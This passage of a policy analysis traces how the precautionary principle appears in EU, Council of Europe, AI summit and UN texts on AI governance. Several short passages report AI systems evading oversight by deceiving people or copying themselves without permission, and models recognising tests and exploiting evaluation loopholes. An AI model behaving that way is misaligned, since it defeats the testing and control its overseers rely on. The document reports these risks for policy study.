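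The recital is a legal citation because it names the principle and treats it as established. It creates no duty, since recitals explain the purpose of the provisions that follow, and this document is voluntary. Recitals can still guide interpretation. Under recital (i), readers should interpret all the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If a company and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, disagreed about how cautious an "appropriate" measure had to be, the office could cite both recitals to support the stricter reading.

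### What the drafters removed

The drafts gave the precautionary principle a firmer legal basis than the final text does. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* both cited Article 191 TFEU. The final text omits this citation, and the drafters also weakened or removed other passages on uncertainty.

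| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the principle | "see Article 191 TFEU" | "laid down in Article 191 TFEU" | none |
| Extrapolation from trends | signatories "will take" it into account | signatories "will take" it into account | signatories recognise that they should |
| Recital on the depth of assessment | detail matters more where capabilities and impacts are uncertain | greater uncertainty calls for more thorough work | depth depends on the risk, with no mention of uncertainty |
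| Unacceptable risk | at least one such level for each identified risk | at least one such level for each selected risk | at least one level that the model has not reached |

The recital probably dates from the revision in late 2024. In the first draft, which the European Commission published that November, the recitals on systemic risks do not mention precaution.

The experts gave no reason for deleting the treaty reference. They may have found an article on environmental policy an awkward source for rules about cyberattacks and weapons. It is less likely that they were cutting citations generally, because other recitals in the final text still cite articles of the AI Act and a directive on whistleblowers. Their statement mentions "challenging legal constraints" but does not connect them with this passage. They were not deliberately avoiding the word, since the principle itself stayed in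 the text under its own heading. Without the reference, the recital no longer shows which version of the principle the signatories recognise or where it comes from.

The change to the recital on depth of assessment matters more. The third draft required a company to study its model more thoroughly if it understood the model poorly. In the final recital, the depth of study depends on the size of the risk, which is hard to judge for a model that nobody understands well. A company could argue that because it has found little risk, it doesn't need to look further.

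In the second draft's introduction, the experts had gone further and suggested designing the rules so that a company facing a severe risk would have to either reduce it or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of its happening. That would have put the burden of proof on the company. In the third draft, which the European Commission published, the experts kept the general statement that rules should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm" but dropped the demand for a demonstration. Both drafts placed the statement under the heading of proportionality, a principle that usually limits precautionary measures but here was a reason for stricter ones.

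About 1,000 stakeholders, including companies and government representatives, took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Any of them could have asked for these changes.

### Precaution in the Code's measures

The Code's strongest precautionary rules do not use the word. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must address this before continuing, which may require adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

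Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin for what the company does not know. Its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without further protection if it completes more than 50 per cent of the steps in a test of bioweapon planning. The model completes 42 per cent, which would pass without a margin. But users of earlier models found better prompting methods within months and raised such scores by about 10 points. With a 10-point margin, the model's score counts as 52 per cent and it fails, although nobody has seen it score above 42.

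Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Although this requirement is not labelled as precaution, it is a fairly strong form of it, because the company has to make a case for safety before it goes ahead.

The Code's weak point is that each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The Commission's 2000 Communication leaves that judgement to politicians. Under the Code, a company only has to describe whether government input influences its decisions and, if so, by what process. The AI Office can criticise a company's criteria, but the Code sets no common limit for all models.

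The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, even though recital (g) accepts that the data may not allow a complete assessment. The estimate need not be a number, so a company may enter "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. "Unlikely" can mean that careful tests found nothing, or that nobody knew how to test. The safety margin is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only if the company admits how little it knows.

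None of these measures depends on the precautionary principle. Without recital (g), a signatory would still have to apply a safety margin and hold back a model with unacceptable risks.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law based on the treaty articles about the internal market and data protection, not on Article 191. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which suits prevention better than precaution. Its definition of systemic risk is a little wider and includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it excludes dangers that nobody can yet foresee.

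Article 5 prohibits eight practices, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and predicting from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime. The Act's recitals justify these prohibitions mainly by the Union's values and by fundamental rights, such as dignity, equality and privacy. Like UNESCO's objection to social scoring, these grounds do not depend on an unsettled scientific question.

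Two of the bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, apply where a system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it. Authorities can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but they need a fairly good idea of the danger, so these bans are closer to prevention than to precaution.

Of the bans in Article 5, the one on inferring people's emotions at work and in schools is the most plausibly precautionary. The recitals express serious doubts about the technology's scientific basis, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. But, as in paragraph 86 of UNESCO's Recommendation, the doubt is mainly about whether the technology works. The recitals add that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and that the results can be discriminatory. The ban would make sense on those grounds alone. The Global Call for AI Red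 Lines cites Article 5 as a precedent, but the article is as weak a precedent for acting on uncertain harms as UNESCO's ban.

The rules for general-purpose models are more precautionary. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Extra duties then apply even if nobody has found anything dangerous about the model. A provider who disagrees has the burden of proving that the model is an exception.

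This threshold can also catch harmless cases, a common drawback of precautionary rules. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced. They asked the Commission to update it and give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Both requests fit the 2000 Communication, under which officials should review precautionary measures as knowledge improves.

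The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". That standard requires more than suspicion but less than proof, much like the court's approach in the Pfizer case. Under the timetable adopted with the Act, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Breaches of the legal duties behind the Code's measures could therefore be fined from that date, while recital (g) remained only an aid to interpretation.

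A court could still use the precautionary principle to interpret the Act, because general principles of EU law apply even where legislators do not repeat them. This would be easiest for risks to health and safety, where courts have already applied the principle. Courts would have to extend it to cover discrimination or election interference.

### The Council of Europe's 2020 Recommendation

The most direct European statement on precaution and AI comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* concerns the effects of "algorithmic systems" on human rights. The term covers AI and simpler software that sorts data or makes decisions. Governments adopted the text on 8 April 2020, more than a year before UNESCO's.

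Paragraph 14 notes that even the people who design or operate a system often do not know what information it relies on and are likely to be unsure how it will affect users and society. Paragraph 15 asks member states to take "a precautionary approach" and to "require the refusal of certain systems" when deployment "leads to high risks of irreversible damage" or when a system is so opaque that human control and oversight become impractical.

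The first condition resembles the Rio Declaration but concerns damage to human rights instead of the environment. It is narrower in one respect because it excludes serious harm that people could later repair. The remedy is much stronger, since paragraph 15 asks governments to require a refusal, not just to stop using uncertainty as a reason for delay.

The second condition is more unusual because it requires no sign of damage. A system can be refused solely because nobody can supervise it. The reasoning seems to be that people who cannot see how a system works will not notice when it goes wrong. A critic could reply that many useful systems are opaque, including most large AI models, and that testing their results can partly replace understanding how they work. The word "impractical" allows for that reply, since good tests may make oversight practical again.

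The Recommendation also has a section called "Precautionary measures". Most of it concerns ordinary good administration: impact assessments, independent review, trained staff and public debate. Paragraph 5.4 is firmer, stating that public authorities should not use a system if an assessment finds significant risks to human rights that cannot be mitigated. If they already use the system, they should stop at least until they have reduced the risk. This is mostly prevention rather than precaution, because the assessment has already identified the risk.

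Paragraph 5.6 comes closer to precaution in the legal sense. Under it, states should watch for situations where several algorithmic systems operate in the same environment and their possible interactions "require a precautionary approach". Two programs may each pass when tested separately and still cause harm together, for instance if a bank's credit model and a landlord's screening program each count a rejection by the other against an applicant.

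The draft already included precautionary measures to maintain control over algorithmic systems, according to Digital Watch's earlier summary, *The Council of Europe (CoE) Drafts Recommendation and Guidelines*. When the Council of Europe announced the final text, it urged member states to be precautionary whenever they develop or use such systems, as quoted in Statewatch's *CoE*. This is broader than paragraph 15, which calls for refusing only "certain systems".

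The passage only loosely counts as a legal citation. The Council of Europe names precaution but does not present it as an existing rule or cite any source for it, environmental or otherwise. It bases the recommendation's authority on the European Convention on Human Rights. The recommendation creates no duty of its own, though the Council of Europe asks governments to review regularly how they have applied it and to report to one another. The reference to precaution is substantive because it specifies what governments should do and when.

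### The 2024 Framework Convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Unlike the 2020 Recommendation, it is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Its articles do not mention precaution.

Article 16 uses the language of risk management instead. States must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and they must consider "actual and potential impacts". The word "potential" allows action before harm occurs, so the article is mildly precautionary without using the term. The measures should take account of the severity and probability of the impacts, and states should require testing before first use "where appropriate".

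Under the fourth paragraph of the article, each party "shall assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or some other suitable measure against uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The word "shall" makes this assessment a legal duty, but a government can conclude that no ban is necessary. It also decides for itself whether a use is incompatible.

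The explanatory report, an official commentary on the treaty, treats bans and moratoria as measures for unacceptable risks. It advises governments to check first whether they can reduce the risk another way, and to set up reviews so they can lift a restriction once it is no longer necessary. This advice is close to the Commission's conditions of proportionality and review, though the report does not name the precautionary principle.

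The wording changed considerably, from "require the refusal" in 2020 to "assess the need" in 2024. Governments are usually more careful with a text that will bind them. A wider group also negotiated the 2024 text, including the United States, which has long opposed precaution as a legal principle. Or the drafters may have preferred the vocabulary of risk management, which the AI Act also uses. These explanations are possible, but they are not evidence that the drafters deliberately avoided precaution.

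Suppose a welfare office wants to use an opaque program to decide who loses benefits for suspected fraud. Nobody has measured its error rate, and the staff cannot explain or check its results. Under the 2020 Recommendation, the government should have the program refused because oversight is impractical. The AI Act treats such a program as high-risk but allows it if the provider and the office meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight. Under the Framework Convention, the government must identify and reduce the risks, but it must consider a ban only if it already believes the program is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

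## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one declaration. These declarations are very soft law, because in most sentences governments only "recognize", "affirm" or "note" something. They matter mainly because of who agreed to them. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

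None of the declarations contains the word "precaution" or "precautionary", but their statements about harm and uncertainty changed a great deal in 27 months.

| Text | Who agreed | Harm | Uncertainty | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "serious, even catastrophic" | capabilities "not fully understood" | research and "risk-based policies" |
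| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | a "broad range of risks" | a need for more evidence | cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades oversight | a need for more "empirical data" | thresholds for severe risk; "proactive measures" |
| Paris | 61 countries and regional blocs | risks to "information integrity" | only about effects on jobs | observatories on energy and jobs |
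| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | none | only about "security aspects" | voluntary platforms and guidance |

### Catastrophic harm and "pro-innovation" rules at Bletchley

The Bletchley signatories were most worried about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they accept that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it, and that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

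Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration starts from much the same premises as the Bletchley Declaration and rules out using a lack of certainty as a reason for delay. The Bletchley signatories instead called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks "and of actions to address them".

Their one sentence on how to regulate leans slightly away from precaution. Countries "should consider the importance of" an approach that is "pro-innovation and proportionate" and that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Proportionality is compatible with precaution, and the European Commission requires precautionary measures to be proportionate. But "pro-innovation" favours innovation before anyone has weighed a particular measure. The verbs lean the same way, since a government can take a risk into account and still accept it.

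The signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This wording puts understanding before action and leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. The signatories give developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but do not make a model's release depend on the test results.

A precautionary sentence adapted from the Rio Declaration might have read, in the same place: "Where frontier AI threatens serious or irreversible harm, governments shall not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures." The declaration's description of frontier AI would have met both conditions, the threat of serious or irreversible harm and the lack of full scientific certainty.

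A government laboratory might find that a new model gives partly correct advice on how to make a virus more contagious, while the laboratory's experts disagree about whether the advice would help a beginner. The actual declaration would allow a minister to leave the model on sale while commissioning another year of tests. Under the Rio-style sentence, the minister could also leave it on sale, but would need a reason other than the experts' disagreement, such as the cost of a restriction. Under a strong version like the one in the World Charter for Nature, the model would stay off the market until the developer showed that its benefits outweighed the possible damage.

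The weak version would therefore have committed governments to fairly little, but it would have removed the easiest excuse for delay, which the host had used six days before the summit. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. According to ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, he also promised not to "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand".

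Principle 15 is meant to rule out that argument when the threat is serious. Sunak's point has some merit, since people who misunderstand a technology can easily write bad laws for it. He was also talking about legislation, and a government can take other measures, such as testing models itself. But the speech is the best evidence that the host wanted a summit that took catastrophic harm seriously without committing anyone to regulation.

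*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes parts of a draft dated 16 October, which said that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final version has the much blander "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The draft attributed catastrophic harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which the final version changed to "most significant capabilities". Elsewhere, negotiators replaced "dangerous" with "harmful".

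The negotiators also made one phrase slightly stronger, changing "significant, even catastrophic, harm" to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". "Serious" is also the adjective used in the Rio Declaration. The draft sentence that Milligan and Deutsch quote does not contain the words "hard to predict", so the negotiators may have strengthened the admission of uncertainty too. They seem to have objected more to the idea of machines with ambitions of their own than to the language about harm or uncertainty. The quoted passages do not contain the word "precaution", and nothing shows that a delegation proposed it or objected to it.

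### What ministers added in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, an annexed statement on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. All three are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders endorsed a "risk-based approach" and promised to link their new AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. China signed none of the three texts.

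The ministers were more specific about harm. They said an AI system could pose severe risks if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

They also came closer to precaution than any other summit text. Twice they paired research with action instead of putting one after the other. They wanted to gather more data on the most autonomous systems "at the same time as" they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" those systems' misuse or misalignment (the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend). Near the end, they again called for more data and, in the same sentence, recognised the need for "empirically grounded, proactive measures" against capabilities that could result in severe risks.

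This asks governments to act before the science is complete, which is a weak form of precaution, without naming it. The phrase "empirically grounded" weakens it slightly further, since a reluctant government can always say that the evidence is not yet strong enough. Ministers also promised only modest action. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit.

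### The company thresholds

Sixteen companies also made voluntary pledges in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, although China's government did not join the ministers' text. The landing page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the commitments as an unenacted private-sector proposal.

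According to a UK government press release, each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. The framework would set out when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

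That last promise is stricter than anything in Principle 15, which never requires anyone to stop. The threshold is also set before a model has hurt anyone. People understandably describe such commitments as precautionary.

Precaution applies when people do not know how dangerous something is, whereas a capability threshold applies once a test has shown that a model can do a particular thing. If a company sets its threshold for uncontrolled copying at a model installing itself on an outside server in five out of ten attempts, and its new model succeeds in two, the company can release the model without breaking its promise. The model may be unable to do better, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. The threshold treats both cases the same unless the company has added a safety margin of the kind that the EU's Code of Practice later asked for.

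Tests of this sort have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also warns that finding no risk in testing does not mean the risk is low. Thresholds are therefore weakest when a serious risk may exist but tests have not shown it, which is the situation precaution is meant to address.

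Some companies have done more than their test results required. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. Acting because a danger cannot be excluded is precaution in the ordinary sense, though this was the weak version because the developers still released the models.

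The other difference is that the Seoul companies, like the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, decide for themselves what is "intolerable", and so how much danger the public should have to bear. The Seoul companies agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They also note that some companies look only at marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. A company using that method could find a risk tolerable because a competitor had already created it.

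Twelve companies published or updated their frameworks in 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, calls the frameworks "industry-led", traces work on intolerable risks in AI back to Seoul, and treats the Global Call for AI Red Lines as part of the same effort. The Seoul thresholds concern risk that remains after safeguards, so a company with good enough safeguards may proceed. A red line in the strict sense is a prohibition that holds under any circumstances, so it would still apply to that company.

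### The evidence dilemma

The summits also produced a scientific report. Milligan and Deutsch describe a British proposal, circulated with the Bletchley draft, for an expert panel to compile an annual "state of the science" review from existing research. Ministers in Seoul gave the interim edition a guarded welcome, saying that they "note" it. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, both led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

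The January edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), introduced the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so policymakers will often have to decide before there is much evidence. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible".

The precautionary principle is one answer to this dilemma. Its weak version counts against the second course, and its strong version requires the developer to wait instead. The 2025 edition mentions two practices that may reduce the dilemma. Some early-warning systems trigger protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears, as the Seoul thresholds do. Others put the burden of proof on developers by requiring evidence of safety before they release a model.

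The report describes both practices and recommends neither. The 2026 edition states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". Its advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, whose laws on AI differ widely. The United States is not on the edition's list of nominating governments. Telling governments to apply the precautionary principle would have been a policy recommendation. Presenting the problem as a dilemma allows the report to describe uncertainty without choosing between the errors it can lead to. The European Commission's 2000 Communication divides the work between scientists and politicians in the same way. The framing therefore follows from the report's mandate and is not a sign that precaution was being avoided.

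Calling this a dilemma isn't perfectly neutral, because the word suggests two errors of comparable weight. Principle 15 singles out "irreversible" damage because some errors are much harder to undo than others. A government cannot recall a released pathogen the way it can repeal a useless testing rule. The best counterargument is that rules are also hard to remove, and the 2026 edition warns that early action can entrench ineffective measures.

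The wording on this point changed slightly between editions. The 2025 edition listed harm that could no longer be mitigated among the dangers of waiting. The 2026 edition's main statements of the dilemma refer instead to leaving society "vulnerable", and add that early measures might be "even harmful" as well as ineffective. The change may not have been deliberate, but it gives slightly more weight to the case for waiting. The 2026 summary also expresses the hope that institutions will be able to act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". That is a good rule for prevention, but it is harder to follow when nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood.

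Bengio and colleagues cover red lines briefly, in a table of ways to reduce risk that also lists user vetting, staged release and the "if-then commitments" that companies make in their frameworks. They define red lines as "specific boundaries expressed as capabilities, impact, or types of use", which is broader than a list of banned uses because a boundary can also be a level of capability. They note that red lines appear in public initiatives and legal prohibitions, and cite difficulties in the literature with "consensus and enforceability". They do not say whether governments should adopt red lines, or which ones.

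### Paris and the two refusals

Governments had resolved in Seoul to bring proposals on thresholds to the next summit. The statement prepared for Paris contains none. The text is in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy that the EU's member governments received three days before the summit. (The Council of the European Union is not the Council of Europe.)

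The word "risk" occurs once in the statement, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The participants commend the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The rest of the statement is about wider access to AI, energy use and jobs, and includes a new observatory on AI's energy consumption and a network of observatories to study its effects on work. The participants also acknowledge UNESCO's Recommendation, which names the precautionary principle, but it is one item in a long list of earlier initiatives, and a government does not adopt every rule in a document by acknowledging it.

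Transformer, which covers AI policy, published an earlier draft, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. That draft does not mention precaution either. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final statement as "identical to the leaked draft", but the Council's copy has two small changes: a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, and a new sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance. The leaked draft had no passage on severe risk, so none was cut in those last days.

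There is some evidence that the omission of catastrophic risks was deliberate. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed such risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". France had agreed to the opposite at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Bouverot's remark does not quite reject precaution, because the precautionary approach requires "plausible indications" of a risk, in the words of the Law of the Sea tribunal. Someone who honestly believes there are none can accept the principle and still do nothing. Transformer disputed the factual claim, pointing to growing evidence of misaligned and deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

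Critics attacked the statement mainly for not mentioning those dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Nick Moës, director of the policy organisation The Future Society, described the energy observatory as an "important step forward" but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for what CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* calls "very different reasons". A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the prime minister's spokesperson also said the initiative was not in the country's interest. The first complaint is that the text did too little, and neither complaint concerns precaution.

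The American position has to be inferred mostly from Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February, transcribed in the *Spectator* as *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and offered to talk about opportunity instead. He said that conferences on new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, quotes his qualification that this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

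The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of "precautionary principle-oriented regulation". The phrase fairly describes the speech's tone and fits the long American resistance to precaution as a legal principle. But it is the institute's phrase, not Vance's, so it shows how supporters of light regulation understood the speech, not what American negotiators asked for.

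The speech cannot explain the missing word, because the leaked draft already lacked it twelve days earlier. It also seems unlikely that the French drafters left precaution out to please the new administration in Washington. Their draft stressed diversity, inclusion and sustainability, and Transformer predicted before the summit that this emphasis might keep the Americans from signing.

### New Delhi

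The fourth declaration has far more endorsers than the others. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91.

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". The nearest thing to a safety provision is a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", in which the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". The phrase "deepening our understanding" seems to survive from Bletchley, where governments in 2023 applied it to potential risks and called the task "especially urgent". The 2026 text reads "deepening our understanding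 of the potential security aspects remains important".

The text contains no precaution, either by name or in substance. It doesn't mention prohibitions either, although the campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines had hoped for progress in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a wider change in the summits' agenda, from safety to AI's spread, use and role in development.

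The hosts knew the vocabulary of the earlier summits. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, published the same month, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, highlights "dangerous capability thresholds" and if-then commitments. He also acknowledges "significant evidence gaps" and calls for addressing them "alongside innovation". None of this appears in the declaration, which, unlike a minister's foreword, needed the agreement of dozens of governments.

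Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which in Kratsios's view fear had left "abandoned and unrealized" for decades, and criticised the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear".

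This is a substantive argument against precaution, though the speech does not use the word. Delay also harms people, such as those who go without cheap electricity or a better medicine, and a rule that counts only the harms of acting will miss them. The European Commission's Communication partly answers this objection by requiring officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The word "speculative" is the weaker part of the argument because it covers both dangers that someone has merely imagined and dangers that scientists think plausible but cannot yet measure. Only the first kind falls outside the precautionary principle.

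The United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings sees this as a sign that it may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. The United States had little to object to, since the text uses "voluntary" ten times and does not mention risk.

The record does not show that the Americans had the safety language removed. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft circulated on 10 February, ten days before Kratsios's speech appeared among the summit's results. That draft differs from the final text only in small grammatical corrections and the list of endorsers. The cover note calls it "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. Comparing the two drafts could show whether a passage on severe risks was removed, and minutes could show at whose request. The available record does not give a reason for the declaration's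 omission of risk, or for the omission of precaution at all four summits.

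## United Nations reports and resolutions on AI

The host of each AI summit chose which governments to invite. Every member state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so its resolutions are a better guide to what most of the world will accept.

The longest UN text on governing AI, however, comes from experts. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. Their interim report proposed seven functions for international governance, including horizon scanning for risks, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared the following September. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven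 prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including Bletchley and Seoul.

### "Precaution" in a footnote

The UN AI Advisory Body argues in paragraph 106 of its final report that UN talks on AI could build on norms that states already accept, such as human rights law, environmental law and the law of war. The examples in footnote 27 include both legal senses of "precaution". One is the duty of care in planning an attack, in the phrase "distinction, proportionality and precaution". The other is the "precautionary principle", which appears next to the Paris Agreement on climate change.

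The second use is a legal citation, because the experts name the principle and count it among existing norms. They cite the Paris Agreement for it, but that agreement has no precaution clause of its own. The 1992 climate convention, which is in the same footnote, would have been a better source because it has a clause that closely follows the Rio Declaration. More importantly, the experts do not explain what the principle would require for AI. A delegate could cite the footnote to show that Guterres's advisers saw precaution as part of the legal background, but it supports little beyond that.

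Elsewhere, the report comes closer to precaution without naming it. It says that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve. It also says that the world realised only belatedly that climate change needed a broad collective response, and that governments could organise one for AI from the start. It calls for companies to leave addictive personalised features out of their products because "prevention is better than cure". It also calls for scientific evidence of AI's claimed benefits, much as UNESCO's paragraph 86 does.

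The final report also mentions red lines, most firmly for weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body considers it "essential to identify clear red lines" for unlawful military uses, including using AI to select and attack targets autonomously. Its legal and moral grounds for not letting machines decide to kill would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly, so this red line is no more precautionary than UNESCO's ban on social scoring.

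The best candidate for a precautionary red line is in footnote 30, where the experts suggest that a future meeting could debate prohibitions on developing "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". Such a ban would apply before anyone had built such a system, but the experts mention it only as an example of a topic for discussion. In another footnote, they compare possible red lines to the ban on human cloning and warn that the red lines would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring.

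### A poll, a panel and a dialogue

The Advisory Body responds to uncertain risks mainly by seeking to learn more about them. In May 2024 it asked 348 experts from 68 countries how concerned they were that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Overall, 7 in 10 were concerned or very concerned. The share was 78 per cent for damage to information, such as disinformation, and 75 per cent for the use of AI by states in armed conflict. It was below half for only two risks: unintended actions by autonomous systems, which include loss of human control, and unintended interactions between AI systems.

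A poll like this can help set an agenda, but it is a poor guide to where precaution is needed. One expert may rate loss of control a slight concern because it seems impossible, and another because it seems likely but ten years away. Those two opinions have very different implications under the precautionary principle. The published chart also leaves out the "don't know" answers, which may be the most useful for deciding where precaution applies.

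The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel that would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties, and issue extra reports when new risks emerged. The panel could run for an initial three to five years. Governments would discuss its findings at a policy dialogue twice a year, where they could also voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The body compared this arrangement to the relationship between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science, and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate.

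The experts also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one "currently", for three reasons. First, large international institutions are difficult to build in practice. Second, feedback from their consultations was that monitoring and enforcement would require treaty obligations to be in place, and that nobody had yet made the case for such obligations. Some of those consulted disagreed and asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". Third, the experts did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities. They wrote that the calculation might change "if or when risks become more acute".

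The first two reasons are compatible with precaution. An agency with no treaty to enforce would protect nobody, and the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. The third is harder to defend, because under Principle 15 uncertainty about a serious threat is not a reason to postpone such measures. In the precedents the experts cite, governments also built institutions after the damage or the danger was plain. The world wars led to the modern international system, and ever more powerful weapons led to treaties limiting their spread.

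### Can governments learn first and regulate later?

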